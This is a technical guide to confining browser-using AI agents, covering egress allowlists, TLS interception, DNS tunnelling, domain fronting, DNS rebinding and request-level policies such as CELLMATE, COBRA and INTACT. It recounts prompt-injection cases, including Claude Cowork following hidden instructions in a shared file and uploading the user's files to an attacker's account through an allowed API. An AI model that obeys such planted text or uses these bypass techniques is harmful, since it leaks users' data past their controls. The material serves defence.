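The firewall controls only the network. By design, the agent can read any file that the runner's user can read, including SSH keys. For the invoice task, the command could look like this:

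```
sudo awf \
  --allow-domains portal.supplier.example,files.supplier.example,cdn.jsdelivr.net \
  -- your-agent-command
```

The network-level allowlist is the same list as in the browser example, but it also applies to the Python script. If the agent's program calls its language model from inside the container, the model provider's domain has to be on the list as well.

GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes ready-made bundles of domains, such as `python` for Python packages and `playwright` for Playwright's domains. The bookkeeper needs neither if the software is already installed. Each GitHub entry also covers its subdomains, whereas Docker and Codex treat a plain entry as one exact host.

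Docker's terms can mislead operators because they reverse the usual meanings of "allowlist" and "denylist". Docker's *Network policies*, which describes an experimental feature for agent sandboxes, uses "allowlist mode" for a policy that permits all traffic except what the operator blocks. The setting most people would call an allowlist is `--policy deny`, which Docker calls "denylist mode". New sandboxes start with the permissive policy.

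### The AWS design

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers AgentCore Browser, a hosted browser for agents, and AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted environment for their code. *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (AWS, April 2026) shows how to put both behind AWS Network Firewall, a managed filter for traffic in Amazon's cloud.

The browser runs in a private part of the customer's cloud network and has no public address. When it opens the supplier's portal, routing tables send the connection first to a gateway, which replaces the browser's private address with a public one, and then to the firewall. The firewall reads the SNI field and either forwards the traffic to the internet or drops it. The Code Interpreter can use the same route.

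The firewall can't check the host name when the first packet arrives, because the browser sends the name in the SNI field only after the TCP handshake, the short exchange that opens a connection. AWS therefore tells customers to choose a default rule called `drop_established`, which lets the handshake finish and then drops the connection if the name isn't on the list. The `drop_strict` rule would block the handshake, so even allowed sites would fail. With `drop_established`, an unlisted server can receive a connection attempt, but not the request that would have followed.

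| | GitHub's firewall | AWS Network Firewall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | On the machine that runs the agent | In the cloud network, away from the agent |
| How traffic gets there | iptables rewrites the destination | Routing tables |
| Who connects to the website | Squid | The browser or script, through the firewall |
| Usual sign of a blocked site | 403 error | Timeout |
| DNS lookups | Only to approved servers | Past the firewall, through AWS's own resolver |

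The errors can confuse someone who moves between the two. On AWS, a 403 error from an allowed site usually means the website itself has detected a bot.

The AWS design keeps the firewall outside the browser's environment, so root access inside that environment wouldn't give an attacker control of the firewall. But the operator has to configure the routing correctly, because return traffic bypasses the firewall if one routing table is missing. Companies that share a firewall among several cloud networks must also list the other networks' addresses in a variable called `HOME_NET`, because by default the domain rules cover only the network where the firewall is.

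AWS's sample allowlist includes `.amazonaws.com`, where the leading dot covers all subdomains. Many AWS customers have public storage buckets and programs at addresses under that domain, so an attacker could rent a bucket that the allowlist would permit. AWS warns about this and recommends replacing the broad entry with VPC endpoints, which are private connections to its services.

### What TLS interception adds

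An ordinary egress proxy sees only the host name, the port, and the timing and amount of traffic. With TLS interception, the proxy also decrypts HTTPS traffic. The browser sets up an encrypted connection to the proxy, which reads and checks the request, then sends it to the website over a separate encrypted connection.

| | Host-name filtering | TLS interception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host name and port | Visible | Visible |
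| Path, such as `/invoices/4471` | Hidden | Visible |
| Method, headers and cookies | Hidden | Visible |
| Passwords and page contents | Hidden | Visible |
| Extra certificate in the browser | Not needed | Needed |
| Apps that accept only one particular certificate | Work | Fail |

The certificate is needed because HTTPS is designed to prevent this kind of reading. A browser accepts a website only if a certificate authority (CA) it trusts has signed the site's certificate. An intercepting proxy has to make its own certificate for every site, so the operator creates a private CA and configures the browser to trust it. Anyone who stole that CA's key could impersonate any website to that browser.

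GitHub reduces this risk in its optional interception mode, which it calls SSL Bump. Each run creates a new CA that is valid for at most a day. Only the agent's container trusts it, and the firewall deletes the key afterwards. AWS demonstrates in a tutorial that its hosted browser also accepts a custom CA.

Some programs still fail because they accept only a certificate specified in advance, a practice called certificate pinning. Docker's sandbox intercepts HTTPS by default but has a bypass list for the services these programs connect to. For hosts on that list, the proxy checks only the name and port.

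The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. In the invoice task, the proxy would handle the portal password, the session cookie and the supplier's prices in readable form. The bookkeeper's employer may not mind if it runs the proxy itself, but careless logging could leave passwords in a log file that nobody thinks of as sensitive. GitHub filters by host name by default for similar reasons. It acknowledges that interception might catch stolen data in a request body, but it didn't want to break certificate pinning or end-to-end encryption.

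The operator can also intercept traffic to only some sites. They might leave traffic to the supplier's portal encrypted end to end, but decrypt traffic to a large shared site so they can apply rules to individual paths. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* mentions a separate proxy service, still in preview, that can filter by URL path and HTTP method.

### DNS lookups can carry data

A program can send data out through DNS by encoding it in a long made-up subdomain and looking up that name. The query eventually reaches the DNS server responsible for the parent domain, and the server's owner can read it. This technique, called DNS tunnelling, works even if the program never connects to the domain, so a proxy that checks only web connections would miss it.

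GitHub's firewall allows DNS queries only to approved servers, by default Google's. This stops a program from querying an attacker's server directly, but it may not stop the program from reaching that server indirectly, since Google's servers forward queries they can't answer themselves. AWS describes the same problem with its own resolver, whose traffic never goes through Network Firewall.

In April 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a gap in the network isolation of AgentCore Code Interpreter. According to the technical blog haitmg.pl, the tool's "sandbox" mode could still resolve external domain names and reach Amazon's storage service, although its name suggests that both would be blocked.

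The remedy is to apply the allowlist to DNS lookups as well. AWS sells a separate DNS Firewall that can refuse to resolve any name not on a list. The sample design in AWS's *Network architecture* can run it in an observation mode or an enforcement mode. Observation mode only logs unlisted names, which is useful for building the list, while enforcement mode blocks them. The DNS Firewall covers only queries to AWS's resolver, so the network firewall has to block queries to other DNS servers.

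A container without a network avoids much of this work. Its programs can't make DNS queries, and the proxy can check a name before looking it up. An attacker could still put data in the name sent to the proxy, but the proxy would refuse it without querying a DNS server. For the bookkeeper's three domains, this is probably the simplest arrangement.

DNS queries can also travel inside HTTPS. If the allowlist includes a host that answers them, the traffic looks to the proxy like a normal encrypted connection to an allowed name. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, the security guide of an open-source project that runs Claude Code, lists this as a gap in its host-name filter. The project also denies commands such as curl, but calls that measure advisory because the agent can make the same request in other ways. Keeping public DNS services off the allowlist is safer, as is intercepting TLS where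 an allowed host offers DNS alongside something the agent needs.

### Other protocols and bare IP addresses

A web proxy handles HTTP and HTTPS, but programs can use many other protocols, such as SSH for access to remote machines and UDP for most video calls. If the environment lets these through, the domain allowlist doesn't apply to them.

Docker's sandbox refuses raw outbound TCP and UDP connections, and GitHub's firewall drops everything except web traffic and approved DNS. These restrictions also stop WebRTC's direct connections, which agent-browser has to disable inside the browser. Ordinary websites are rarely affected. Browsers may load pages over HTTP/3, which uses UDP, but they normally fall back to TCP when that fails. An agent that needs SSH access to a particular server requires an extra rule.

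Codex is more permissive. Its proxy supports SOCKS5, a protocol that can carry many kinds of traffic, and allows UDP over it by default. An operator who needs only web pages can turn off `enable_socks5_udp`.

AWS's sample configuration opens all ports and protocols in the security group (the basic filter attached to the browser) and leaves the filtering to Network Firewall. The sample's domain list covers only HTTP and TLS. AWS recommends further firewall rules that allow only the expected protocol on each port, such as HTTPS on 443, so that other traffic can't pass through a web port.

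A program can also connect to a numerical address without looking up a name. The effect depends on whether the program or a proxy makes the connection to the website. An ordinary egress proxy looks up the requested name itself and connects to the resulting address, so a false name only leads to the server that really has that name. If the program requests a numerical address instead, the proxy blocks the request because the address isn't on the allowlist.

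AWS Network Firewall filters traffic by the name in the SNI field, or in the Host header of an unencrypted request, but the program sending the traffic chooses the address it goes to. AWS warns that a program could manipulate these fields to get past the filter. It suggests adding DNS Firewall, and IP rules for critical destinations that must stay blocked.

DNS Firewall helps if the program has to look up a forbidden domain's IP address, but not if the attacker has already supplied the address. A stronger fix is to route all traffic through a proxy that makes its own connections. TLS interception can also help if the proxy checks that the server holds a valid certificate for the domain name.

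### Shared content networks

A true host name can still fail to show which site a request will reach. A CDN serves many customers' websites from the same machines. A request to a CDN contains the host name twice, once in the visible SNI field and once in the encrypted Host header, and the two normally match. In domain fronting, the visible name belongs to an allowed site and the encrypted one belongs to another customer of the same CDN. If the CDN routes the request by the encrypted name, it reaches a site that isn't on the allowlist.

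Anthropic, Docker and Apache Magpie all warn that domain fronting can defeat their filters. An ordinary proxy can't detect it because the proxy can read only the allowed domain name, not the different one inside the encrypted request. An intercepting proxy can read both names and refuse the request if they differ. Anthropic advises operators who need this protection to replace Claude Code's built-in proxy with one that intercepts TLS. Docker's proxy intercepts by default. Docker says it can't detect fronting for hosts on the bypass list, and also cautions that fronting may get past its filters in general.

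Fronting requires a CDN that permits the mismatch and an attacker with a site on that CDN, so it takes more preparation than a simple upload. An overly broad allowlist entry is easier to exploit. AWS notes that its documentation pages load files from `cloudfront.net`, the domain of Amazon's CDN, and tells users to add the CDN domains if pages look incomplete. Customers of that CDN get their own subdomains there, so an entry for the whole domain would admit all of them without any need for fronting. The bookkeeper should list the exact host that the portal uses, if it has a stable one.

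A short list also limits ordinary misuse of allowed sites, such as posting stolen data on one of them, which an allowlist doesn't prevent.

### Private addresses and DNS rebinding

Some IP addresses have meaning only within one machine or network. An allowlist has to treat them separately, because any public domain name can point to one.

| Addresses | What they reach |
| --- | --- |
| `127.0.0.0/8` and `::1` | The machine itself (loopback) |
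| `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12` and `192.168.0.0/16` | Devices on a private network |
| `169.254.0.0/16` and `fe80::/10` | The local network link, and on many clouds the metadata service |

A cloud metadata service gives a virtual machine information about itself. This often includes temporary access keys for the customer's cloud account, so that programs on the machine don't need a stored password. A browser agent that can open the service's address might read those keys from the page.

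Suppose someone gains control of one of the supplier's old subdomains and points it at `192.168.1.10`, where the bookkeeper's company keeps its accounting database. If her allowlist contains `*.supplier.example`, a proxy that checks only names would connect the agent to the database. The proxy therefore also has to check the address the name resolves to.

By default, Codex refuses names that resolve to local or private addresses, even if they match the allowlist. An operator who needs a local service must add `localhost` or the exact address, since a wildcard doesn't permit it.

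Docker also blocks private addresses by default, but it skips the address check for explicitly allowed hosts for speed. Another passage in the same document says that the proxy checks allowed domains too, so operators should test this. The risk that an allowed host resolves to a private address is small for a list of three exact hosts, because an attacker would have to take over one of their DNS records, but it grows with every wildcard.

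A single check may not be enough either, because a DNS answer can change within seconds. In DNS rebinding, the attacker's DNS server first returns a harmless public address, which the proxy approves. When the proxy looks up the name again to make the connection, the server returns a private one. To prevent this, the proxy has to connect to the address it checked, which engineers call pinning the address.

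OpenAI describes Codex's own check as best-effort. The check blocks names whose lookup fails or times out, which reduces the risk of DNS rebinding, but complete protection would require pinned addresses. OpenAI also recommends egress controls at a lower level for anyone who expects hostile DNS servers. A firewall rule that blocks private addresses would work whatever DNS returned.

The rule has to apply to the proxy's own connections. If the proxy runs on the bookkeeper's office computer, it can reach the whole office network even when the browser's container can't. The simplest solution may be to put the proxy on a network with nothing private on it.

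Some systems need an exception for local services. GitHub's wider workflow system requires the allowlist to include `host.docker.internal`, a name for the machine that hosts the containers, so that the agent can reach its MCP servers. GitLab's sandbox allows that name and `localhost`, and users can't remove either. Operators of such systems should keep unrelated services off the machine and require a password for any that remain.

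## What can still go wrong on an allowed domain, and do finer rules help?

An allowlist can work as designed and still let data out. PromptArmor found an example in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, and Willison described it on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026).

Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chooses a folder to share with the machine, and an allowlist limits which domains it can contact. The list includes api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs to function. In the attack, a file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through the API with that key, which put them in the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

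Anthropic's engineers, who had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, now suggest treating each entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there, which for api.anthropic.com included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, and rejects requests with any other key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer.

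The bookkeeper could have the same problem if her allowlist includes the model provider's domain, since many providers let customers upload files. She would have to add a similar check on the key or run the agent's program outside the container.

### Strangers' text on trusted sites

Many trusted sites publish text written by strangers. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com admits all the user-generated content there and that an agent could also send data out through the site. The attack on Operator began with an issue that a stranger had posted on GitHub. If the attacker had told Operator to post the stolen email address in a public comment on the same issue, the data wouldn't have had to leave GitHub.

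Tools that fetch content have the same weakness. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file into the model's context. It prefers to inspect such content before the model reads it, because afterwards the logs record only a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

Even a page without user comments may contain text from outsiders, because websites load scripts from advertisers, analytics companies and other third parties. For *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) loaded the front pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026 and recorded which party's script had created or changed each element. Third parties accounted for 22.7% of the elements on an average page. Going by origin alone, the browser attributed only 10% to them, because anything a script writes into a page takes on that page's origin.

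A request-level allowlist reduces this exposure because it stops scripts from unlisted domains from loading, which a navigation-level check doesn't.

### Wildcards for shared services

A wildcard can allow access to far more than one site's functions. In current versions of Docker's sandbox, the operator chooses between the presets Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced blocks unlisted domains but allows a long list of others, including `*.googleapis.com`. Docker cautions that this entry covers many Google services besides the AI ones and recommends removing any entries the operator doesn't need.

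According to Docker's *Local policy*, Balanced also allows `*.blob.core.windows.net` as of version 0.35.0. Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file storage service, uses this domain. As with AWS's `.amazonaws.com` entry, an attacker could rent storage that the wildcard covers.

The bookkeeper is better off starting with Locked Down, which blocks everything, and adding her three domains:

```
sbx policy init deny-all
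sbx policy allow network "portal.supplier.example,files.supplier.example,cdn.jsdelivr.net"
sbx policy ls
```

The last command lists the active rules, which is useful because Docker's add-on packages, called kits, can add their own rules, including the kits for common agents. On a company computer, the employer's central policy may also replace the local rules entirely.

When a task needs cloud storage and each customer's files have their own host name, the operator can allow only the one the task needs. Vercel, for instance, says the domain rules in its sandboxes can single out one bucket (a customer's storage area) in Amazon's S3 service.

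An exact host name can still be too broad. The bookkeeper's list includes `cdn.jsdelivr.net`, which serves files from public code packages, and anyone can publish a package. A rule that admits only the library the portal uses has to include the path.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

The Gemini-based agent in Google's Chrome browser has separate rules for reading a site and acting on it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, in which Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task. The agent can read content from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones.

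Suppose a user asks the agent to add the ingredients for a recipe to a basket at an online grocer. The agent only needs to read the recipe site, but it has to act on the grocer's site. If a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open the user's email, Chrome should refuse, because the email site is unrelated to the task and therefore in neither set.

A gating function decides which origins to add. The planning model, which reads web pages and may be manipulated by an injection, can propose an origin but can't add it. The gating function doesn't receive the pages' content, so hostile text can't reach it directly.

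When the planner or a page tries to navigate to a new origin, a separate Gemini model judges whether that origin is relevant to the task before Chrome loads the page. An address can carry stolen data, so a fixed rule requires any address the model writes to be known and public. Chrome also prevents the model from seeing embedded frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements.

This addresses one of the main dangers of a logged-in browser, which is that text on one site can lead the agent to act on another. But Parker gives no error rates for the gating function, and a model can misjudge relevance. Google also started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could act on any origin it was allowed to read.

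Iqbal points out that Chrome's frame filter also lets through text that a third-party script writes into the main page, because that text has the main page's origin. On the pages he tested, identifying third-party elements by origin missed 58.7% of them.

Within a read-writable site, the sets don't distinguish between actions. For example, they treat downloading an invoice from a supplier's portal the same as changing the company's bank details there. Chrome asks the user to confirm purchases, messages and other consequential steps, but people review these requests less carefully as they become more numerous. To distinguish these actions, a rule would have to specify more than the origin.

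### How CELLMATE names and restricts actions

CELLMATE, by Meng and colleagues, supplies that detail by checking the web requests that the browser sends, since a request, unlike a click, usually identifies an operation. When someone adds an SSH key on GitLab, for example, the browser always sends a POST request to the same address, whichever buttons the person used. The POST method normally means that the browser is submitting something, while GET, the other common method, normally means that it is asking for something.

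CELLMATE needs a map of each website, called an agent sitemap, that links requests to named actions. A separate library of policies determines what the agent may do with each action. Part of the Amazon example looks like this, with asterisks for text that can vary:

| Request | Named action | Available policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GET `www.amazon.com/gp/cart/view.html*` | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST `www.amazon.com/cart*` | UpdateCart | Allow |
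| POST `www.amazon.com/checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is within a limit |

Suppose the user writes, "View my current shopping cart on Amazon and check out if the total is under 50 dollars." CELLMATE turns this into rules in four steps:

1. A language model reads the request and predicts which websites the task involves, in this case amazon.com.
2. The model receives Amazon's policies and picks the smallest set that the task needs. Here it chooses the policy for viewing the cart and the one for placing an order, with a limit of 50.
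3. The user sees the chosen policies with descriptions, and can correct them before confirming.
4. A Chrome extension compares every request from the agent's browser session with the confirmed policies.

The model doesn't read any web pages in the first two steps, so a hostile page can't influence its choice of policies. Once the user has confirmed the policies, only the user can change them. An injection could make the agent try to update the cart, but the extension would block the request because no selected policy allows it.

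Even a simple price limit on Amazon orders is hard to enforce. The order request doesn't contain the total, so CELLMATE's extension reads it from the checkout page and stores it, because that page disappears before the request is sent. An agent could also place two $49 orders and stay under the limit each time, so CELLMATE can count orders. The agent might also order before the page has updated the total. The researchers slow down the agent's actions to make this less likely, but say that complete protection needs the website's cooperation.

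CELLMATE grants no access if the user doesn't say which website to use, and it blocks actions on unrelated domains during the task. But the sitemap is a weak point. The researchers say that an incomplete or incorrect sitemap leaves users with whatever protection they had before, so an action missing from the sitemap may be unprotected.

The finished policy also includes an ordinary domain allowlist, because Amazon's pages load images and other files from other domains. The researchers' sample contains `*.amazon-adsystem.com` and `*.amazon.dev`, so some of the wildcard problem remains.

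### How CELLMATE performed

Meng and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 choose the right policies for 209 tasks. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the smallest sufficient set, which two researchers had worked out for each task.

| Websites | Tasks | Correct policies, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 149 | 96.6% to 99.3% |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4% to 100% |
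| Version control, such as GitHub | 24 | 95.8% to 100% |

Conditions were harder for the models to get right. In the 32 retail tasks that needed a value, such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right in 26 to 31.

Adding an unnecessary policy is a worse security mistake than leaving out a needed one. A missing policy makes the task fail, which the user notices, but the user may not notice an extra policy that gives the agent a permission it doesn't need. The confirmation step is supposed to catch extra policies, but it depends on someone reading the list.

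For the security test, the researchers used GitLab tasks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents. In their replication, WASP's own injections succeeded less than 17% of the time against even the most vulnerable model, so blocking them wouldn't have shown much. The researchers instead wrote 12 browser scripts that attempted the attackers' goals directly, as if the agent had already fallen for the injection. The scripts tried to do things like steal access tokens, delete projects and register an attacker's SSH key. With policies for reading and writing issues in place, CELLMATE blocked all 12.

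This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules even when the model has failed completely. It is weaker evidence about everyday use, because every attack needed an action that the policies excluded. The policies also came from only two user tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. The researchers left out WASP's Reddit attacks because those mostly involve harmful text in comments that the agent is allowed to post.

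CELLMATE added little delay. A series of 11 page navigations on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, depending on whether the sitemap had 100 or 300 entries. An agent normally waits far longer for its language model.

CELLMATE can't interpret WebSocket messages because many sites send them in their own formats. Since it runs as a browser extension, it also doesn't monitor network traffic from the agent's scripts.

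The largest practical obstacle is creating the sitemaps. The researchers wrote all 51 entries of their GitLab sitemap by hand, and GitLab is a convenient case because its source code is open and already lists its addresses in an orderly way. They hope website owners will publish sitemaps themselves, as many already do for search engines.

### Host rules and path rules on the same attacks

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much the finer rules add. It presents COBRA, a system that uses a modified version of CELLMATE's enforcement and has one author in common with CELLMATE. The researchers ran 21 WASP attacks twice, first with rules for host names only and then with CELLMATE's sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit.

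| What the attack needs | Attacks | Blocked by host rules | Blocked with sitemaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A request to another domain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A forbidden operation on the allowed site | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Harmful text in a permitted operation | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the 14 cases, the user wanted a comment on a GitLab issue and the injection tried to add a deploy key, which gives its owner access to a project's code. Both requests go to the same host, so a host rule can't separate them, but the sitemap can because their paths differ. The legitimate tasks still worked in every case.

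WASP covers only two websites, and its authors chose the mix of attacks, so its result doesn't show that about three quarters of real attacks stay on one site. It does show that a domain allowlist doesn't stop an attack that stays on an allowed host, and that method and path rules can stop most such attacks that need a forbidden operation.

COBRA also tries to prevent the misuse of permitted actions. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy an item if it costs no more than $50. A hostile seller may be able to trigger the purchase by showing a false price on the page, without injecting any instruction. The researchers call this branch steering, since the attacker steers the agent into a branch of the user's own instructions.

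In COBRA, a planning model writes the whole plan, including its branches, before any model sees a web page. Each branch has its own permitted destinations, operations and values, which expire when the agent leaves that branch. A second model reads the screen and reports what it finds, but can't change the plan. If the plan allows a price of $40 in the order request and the request contains $80, the proxy blocks the request.

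On the researchers' own benchmark, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a system with a fixed plan but no such limits, and never against COBRA. The benchmark defines a successful attack as a harmful action that breaks COBRA's constraints, which makes the zero less surprising and leaves untested whether those constraints were the right ones. COBRA also can't check a price that never appears in the request, as on Amazon.

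Planning in advance makes an agent complete considerably fewer tasks, because a model that hasn't seen a page has to guess what is on it. On 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. These tasks used only host rules, so the path rules can't have caused the drop. An operator could adopt the path rules without the advance planning.

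### Who writes the maps?

Any map of a website has to be maintained. *AC4A* (2026), another proposal for restricting agents, relies on similar files and warns that an error in one can block legitimate access or allow access that should be forbidden. Volunteers or outside companies could maintain the files, since this doesn't require access to the website's server.

Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, doubt that people can map websites by hand on a large scale. Software can derive rules from a live page instead, but doing so exposes it to the text it is supposed to guard against.

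Zingrillo and colleagues' compromise is a tool, MESA, that explores a website and drafts a sitemap for people to review. Uncorrected drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and 18 of 26 tasks on a copy of Reddit. The drafts would save a reviewer much of the typing, but they lack operations needed for more than a quarter of the tasks, so they aren't ready to use as they are. COBRA also stores a fingerprint of each approved sitemap and, if the sitemap changes, falls back to host rules for that site until the user approves the new version.

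### Rules based on page elements

Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses information the browser already has about what each page element can do, rather than a site map. A link can open another page and a button can submit a form, but a plain paragraph can do neither.

An ordinary agent loses this distinction because its model reads the whole page at once, so a sentence in a paragraph can lead it to press a button elsewhere. INTACT shows the model one element at a time, together with the user's request and a short log of the steps so far, which contains no text from the other elements. The model decides whether the task needs this element, and ordinary software carries out the step only if the element supports it. If a third party's script created or changed the element, the software prompts the user first.

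Iqbal tested this on 1,091 real web pages, with one attack inserted into each. He told the model to obey injected instructions, so the test doesn't depend on its ability to resist them. An ordinary planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% led to a proposed step, and the user would have been asked for permission each time. Most of these attacks were instructions to use the attacker's own fields or buttons, such as a "Continue" button that looked like part of a form.

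The isolation raised the median planning time from 2.5 to 83.2 seconds per task, although Iqbal estimates that parallel calls could reduce it to 12.5 seconds. In 3.7% of tasks, a language model that compared the plans judged only the ordinary planner's plan suitable. That is a modest loss, but Iqbal didn't carry out the plans.

INTACT trusts whatever the website's own server delivers, so it would treat a stranger's message on the supplier's portal as the supplier's own content. The message still couldn't direct a click on another element, but if it contained a link, the agent could open that link without asking. INTACT also considers only one page at a time, so it doesn't cover attacks spread over several pages.

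CELLMATE limits which operations the browser can request, whatever led to them, while INTACT limits which parts of a page can lead to an operation, so the two could work together.

### Which requests does the supplier's portal need?

Nobody has published a sitemap for the bookkeeper's portal, so she or a technical colleague has to write one. They can find the necessary requests in the same way as the domains, but this time they also note the methods and paths. For an imaginary portal, the result might look like this:

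| Method | Address | Purpose | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GET | `portal.supplier.example/login` | Show the login form | Allow |
| POST | `portal.supplier.example/login` | Log in | Allow for the company's account |
| GET | `portal.supplier.example/assets/*` | Load the portal's own scripts and images | Allow |
| GET | `portal.supplier.example/invoices?quarter=*` | List a quarter's invoices | Allow |
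| GET | `files.supplier.example/invoices/*.pdf` | Download an invoice | Allow |
| GET | The exact jsDelivr address of the portal's script library | Load the library | Allow |
| POST | `portal.supplier.example/messages` | Send a message | Refuse |
| POST | `portal.supplier.example/account/*` | Change users or bank details | Refuse |
| Any | Any other address | | Refuse |

The last row matters most, because it covers functions that the bookkeeper has never noticed and any that the supplier adds later. It makes the two refusals above it unnecessary, but they help a colleague who reads the list. In CELLMATE's format, the entry for the invoice list would be:

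```json
{
  "semantic_action": "ListInvoices",
  "description": "Show the company's invoices for one quarter",
  "url": "https://portal.supplier.example/invoices?quarter=*",
  "method": "GET",
  "body": {}
}
```

The login rule applies the lesson from Cowork. Another customer of the supplier could have an account on the same portal, and an injected instruction could lead the agent to log in to that account and leave data there. The rule prevents this by checking the user name.

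Wildcards need as much care in paths as in domain names. A shorter pattern, `/invoices*`, would also match `/invoices/4471/share` if the portal had such a page. The wildcard after `quarter=` accepts any text, so listing the permitted values, such as `2026-Q3`, is better.

A request's HTTP method doesn't reliably show what the request does. GET requests should only retrieve information, but some websites let a plain link approve or cancel something, and some POST requests only read data. Websites that use GraphQL, a common query language, often handle all requests by POST at a single address, whether the request fetches an invoice or deletes a user. To distinguish these requests, a rule has to check the request body, which CELLMATE's sitemaps allow but a simple path filter doesn't.

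If the portal has a live chat window, it probably uses a WebSocket. The bookkeeper should block that connection entirely, since the task doesn't need it and the rules can't check its messages.

The rules have to run somewhere with access to request methods and paths, such as a browser extension or a proxy with TLS interception. The effort seems justified for one portal that the agent visits every quarter. An agent that visits unfamiliar websites every day will mostly have to rely on domain rules and something like Chrome's origin sets, because nobody will have mapped those sites in advance.

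Even a perfect map wouldn't stop an attack that needs only permitted requests. For example, a forged note on an invoice could give a new bank account number for the supplier, and the agent might include that false number in its report. The bookkeeper therefore still has to check the number against her own records.

The rules are also weaker when the task involves writing. If she later asks the agent to message a supplier about an invoice, she has to allow POST requests to the message page. A rule can fix the recipient and limit the agent to one message, but it can't distinguish a question about the invoice from a list of another supplier's prices, so she should read the message before the agent sends it.

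## How can the browser and the code be run apart, and what does that prevent?

Allowlists limit where a browser can go, but a page on an allowed site could still break out of the browser and run code on the machine. Playwright's maintainers warn of this and say that "Playwright is not a secure sandbox". A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses the software inside it can reach. Playwright only passes commands to a browser, so this protection has to come from the browser and whatever the operator builds around it.

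If the bookkeeper runs everything on her office computer, such a page could also reach her scripts and keys. If the browser and the code run in separate environments, a page that takes over one doesn't automatically get access to the other.

### Chromium's own sandbox

Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, uses processes called renderers to interpret web pages' HTML and run their scripts. Renderers handle the most dangerous material, so Chromium confines them tightly. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two layers of this confinement.

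Layer 1 isolates the renderer from the rest of the computer. The renderer gets an empty directory in place of the computer's files, and its own process list and network, so it has to go through the main browser process to open a document or contact a server. Layer 2 is a filter called seccomp-bpf, which limits the system calls the renderer can make. System calls are a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Limiting them reduces the number of kernel bugs an attacker can reach from the renderer.

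An attacker who exploits a flaw in the renderer controls a sandboxed process that can do very little, and normally needs another flaw to escape the sandbox. If the sandbox is off, the first flaw gives the attacker all the rights of the user who started the browser.

Operators often switch the sandbox off when they put Chromium in a container. Playwright's *Docker* explains that the official Playwright image runs browsers as root, the administrator account, by default, and that Chromium's sandbox isn't available to root. Changing the user isn't enough, because Chromium builds layer 1 of the sandbox with Linux user namespaces. Docker's default filter, an allowlist of system calls, doesn't let Chromium create them.

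For untrusted websites, Playwright's maintainers recommend a separate user and a slightly more permissive filter:

```
docker run -it --rm \
  --security-opt seccomp=seccomp_profile.json \
  --shm-size=2g --user pwuser \
  mcr.microsoft.com/playwright/python:v1.57.0-noble /bin/bash
```

Their command uses `--ipc=host` where this one uses `--shm-size=2g`. Both prevent Chromium from running out of shared memory, but `--ipc=host` shares the host's memory area with the container, which weakens the separation. The `--shm-size` setting comes from *Three ways you can run Playwright in Docker*, a guide by Browserless, a company that sells remote browsers. The operator should also check that the browser's launch settings leave the sandbox on, since these options make the sandbox possible but don't turn it on.

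Many people take the shortcut of starting Chromium with `--no-sandbox`. Browserless says this is common but acceptable only for someone who fully trusts every page. Sometimes the software adds the flag without the operator choosing it. In *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, an older GitHub discussion, a maintainer of a ready-made browser container says its software does this because the container has no suitable filter. That may have changed, but any container that somebody else built is worth checking for the flag.

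Even with the sandbox on, Playwright's maintainers don't recommend their image for untrusted websites. They intend it for testing and development.

Some operators rely on a stronger container instead. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, demonstrate this with gVisor, a sandbox that puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel. One of their agents runs Chrome as root with Chrome's sandbox off. They point out that root inside gVisor doesn't have root powers on the host, so the host is still well protected. But the agent's own program runs in the same container, where its configuration file includes a chat password. A page that exploited Chrome could probably read that password.

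### One container for the browser and the shell

OpenHands, an open-source agent for software development, originally ran all of its tools together. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a new Docker container for each task, with a small server inside that receives and carries out the agent's actions.

```
Agent program --> Docker container
                    Action server
                      |-- Bash shell
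                      |-- Python (Jupyter)
                      |-- Chromium (through Playwright)
                    Workspace folder, shared with the host
```

The agent program runs outside the container. When the model chooses a click, the program sends it to the action server, which passes it to Chromium and returns the new state of the page. The program also sends shell commands to the action server. The workspace folder contains the user's files, which the agent can change.

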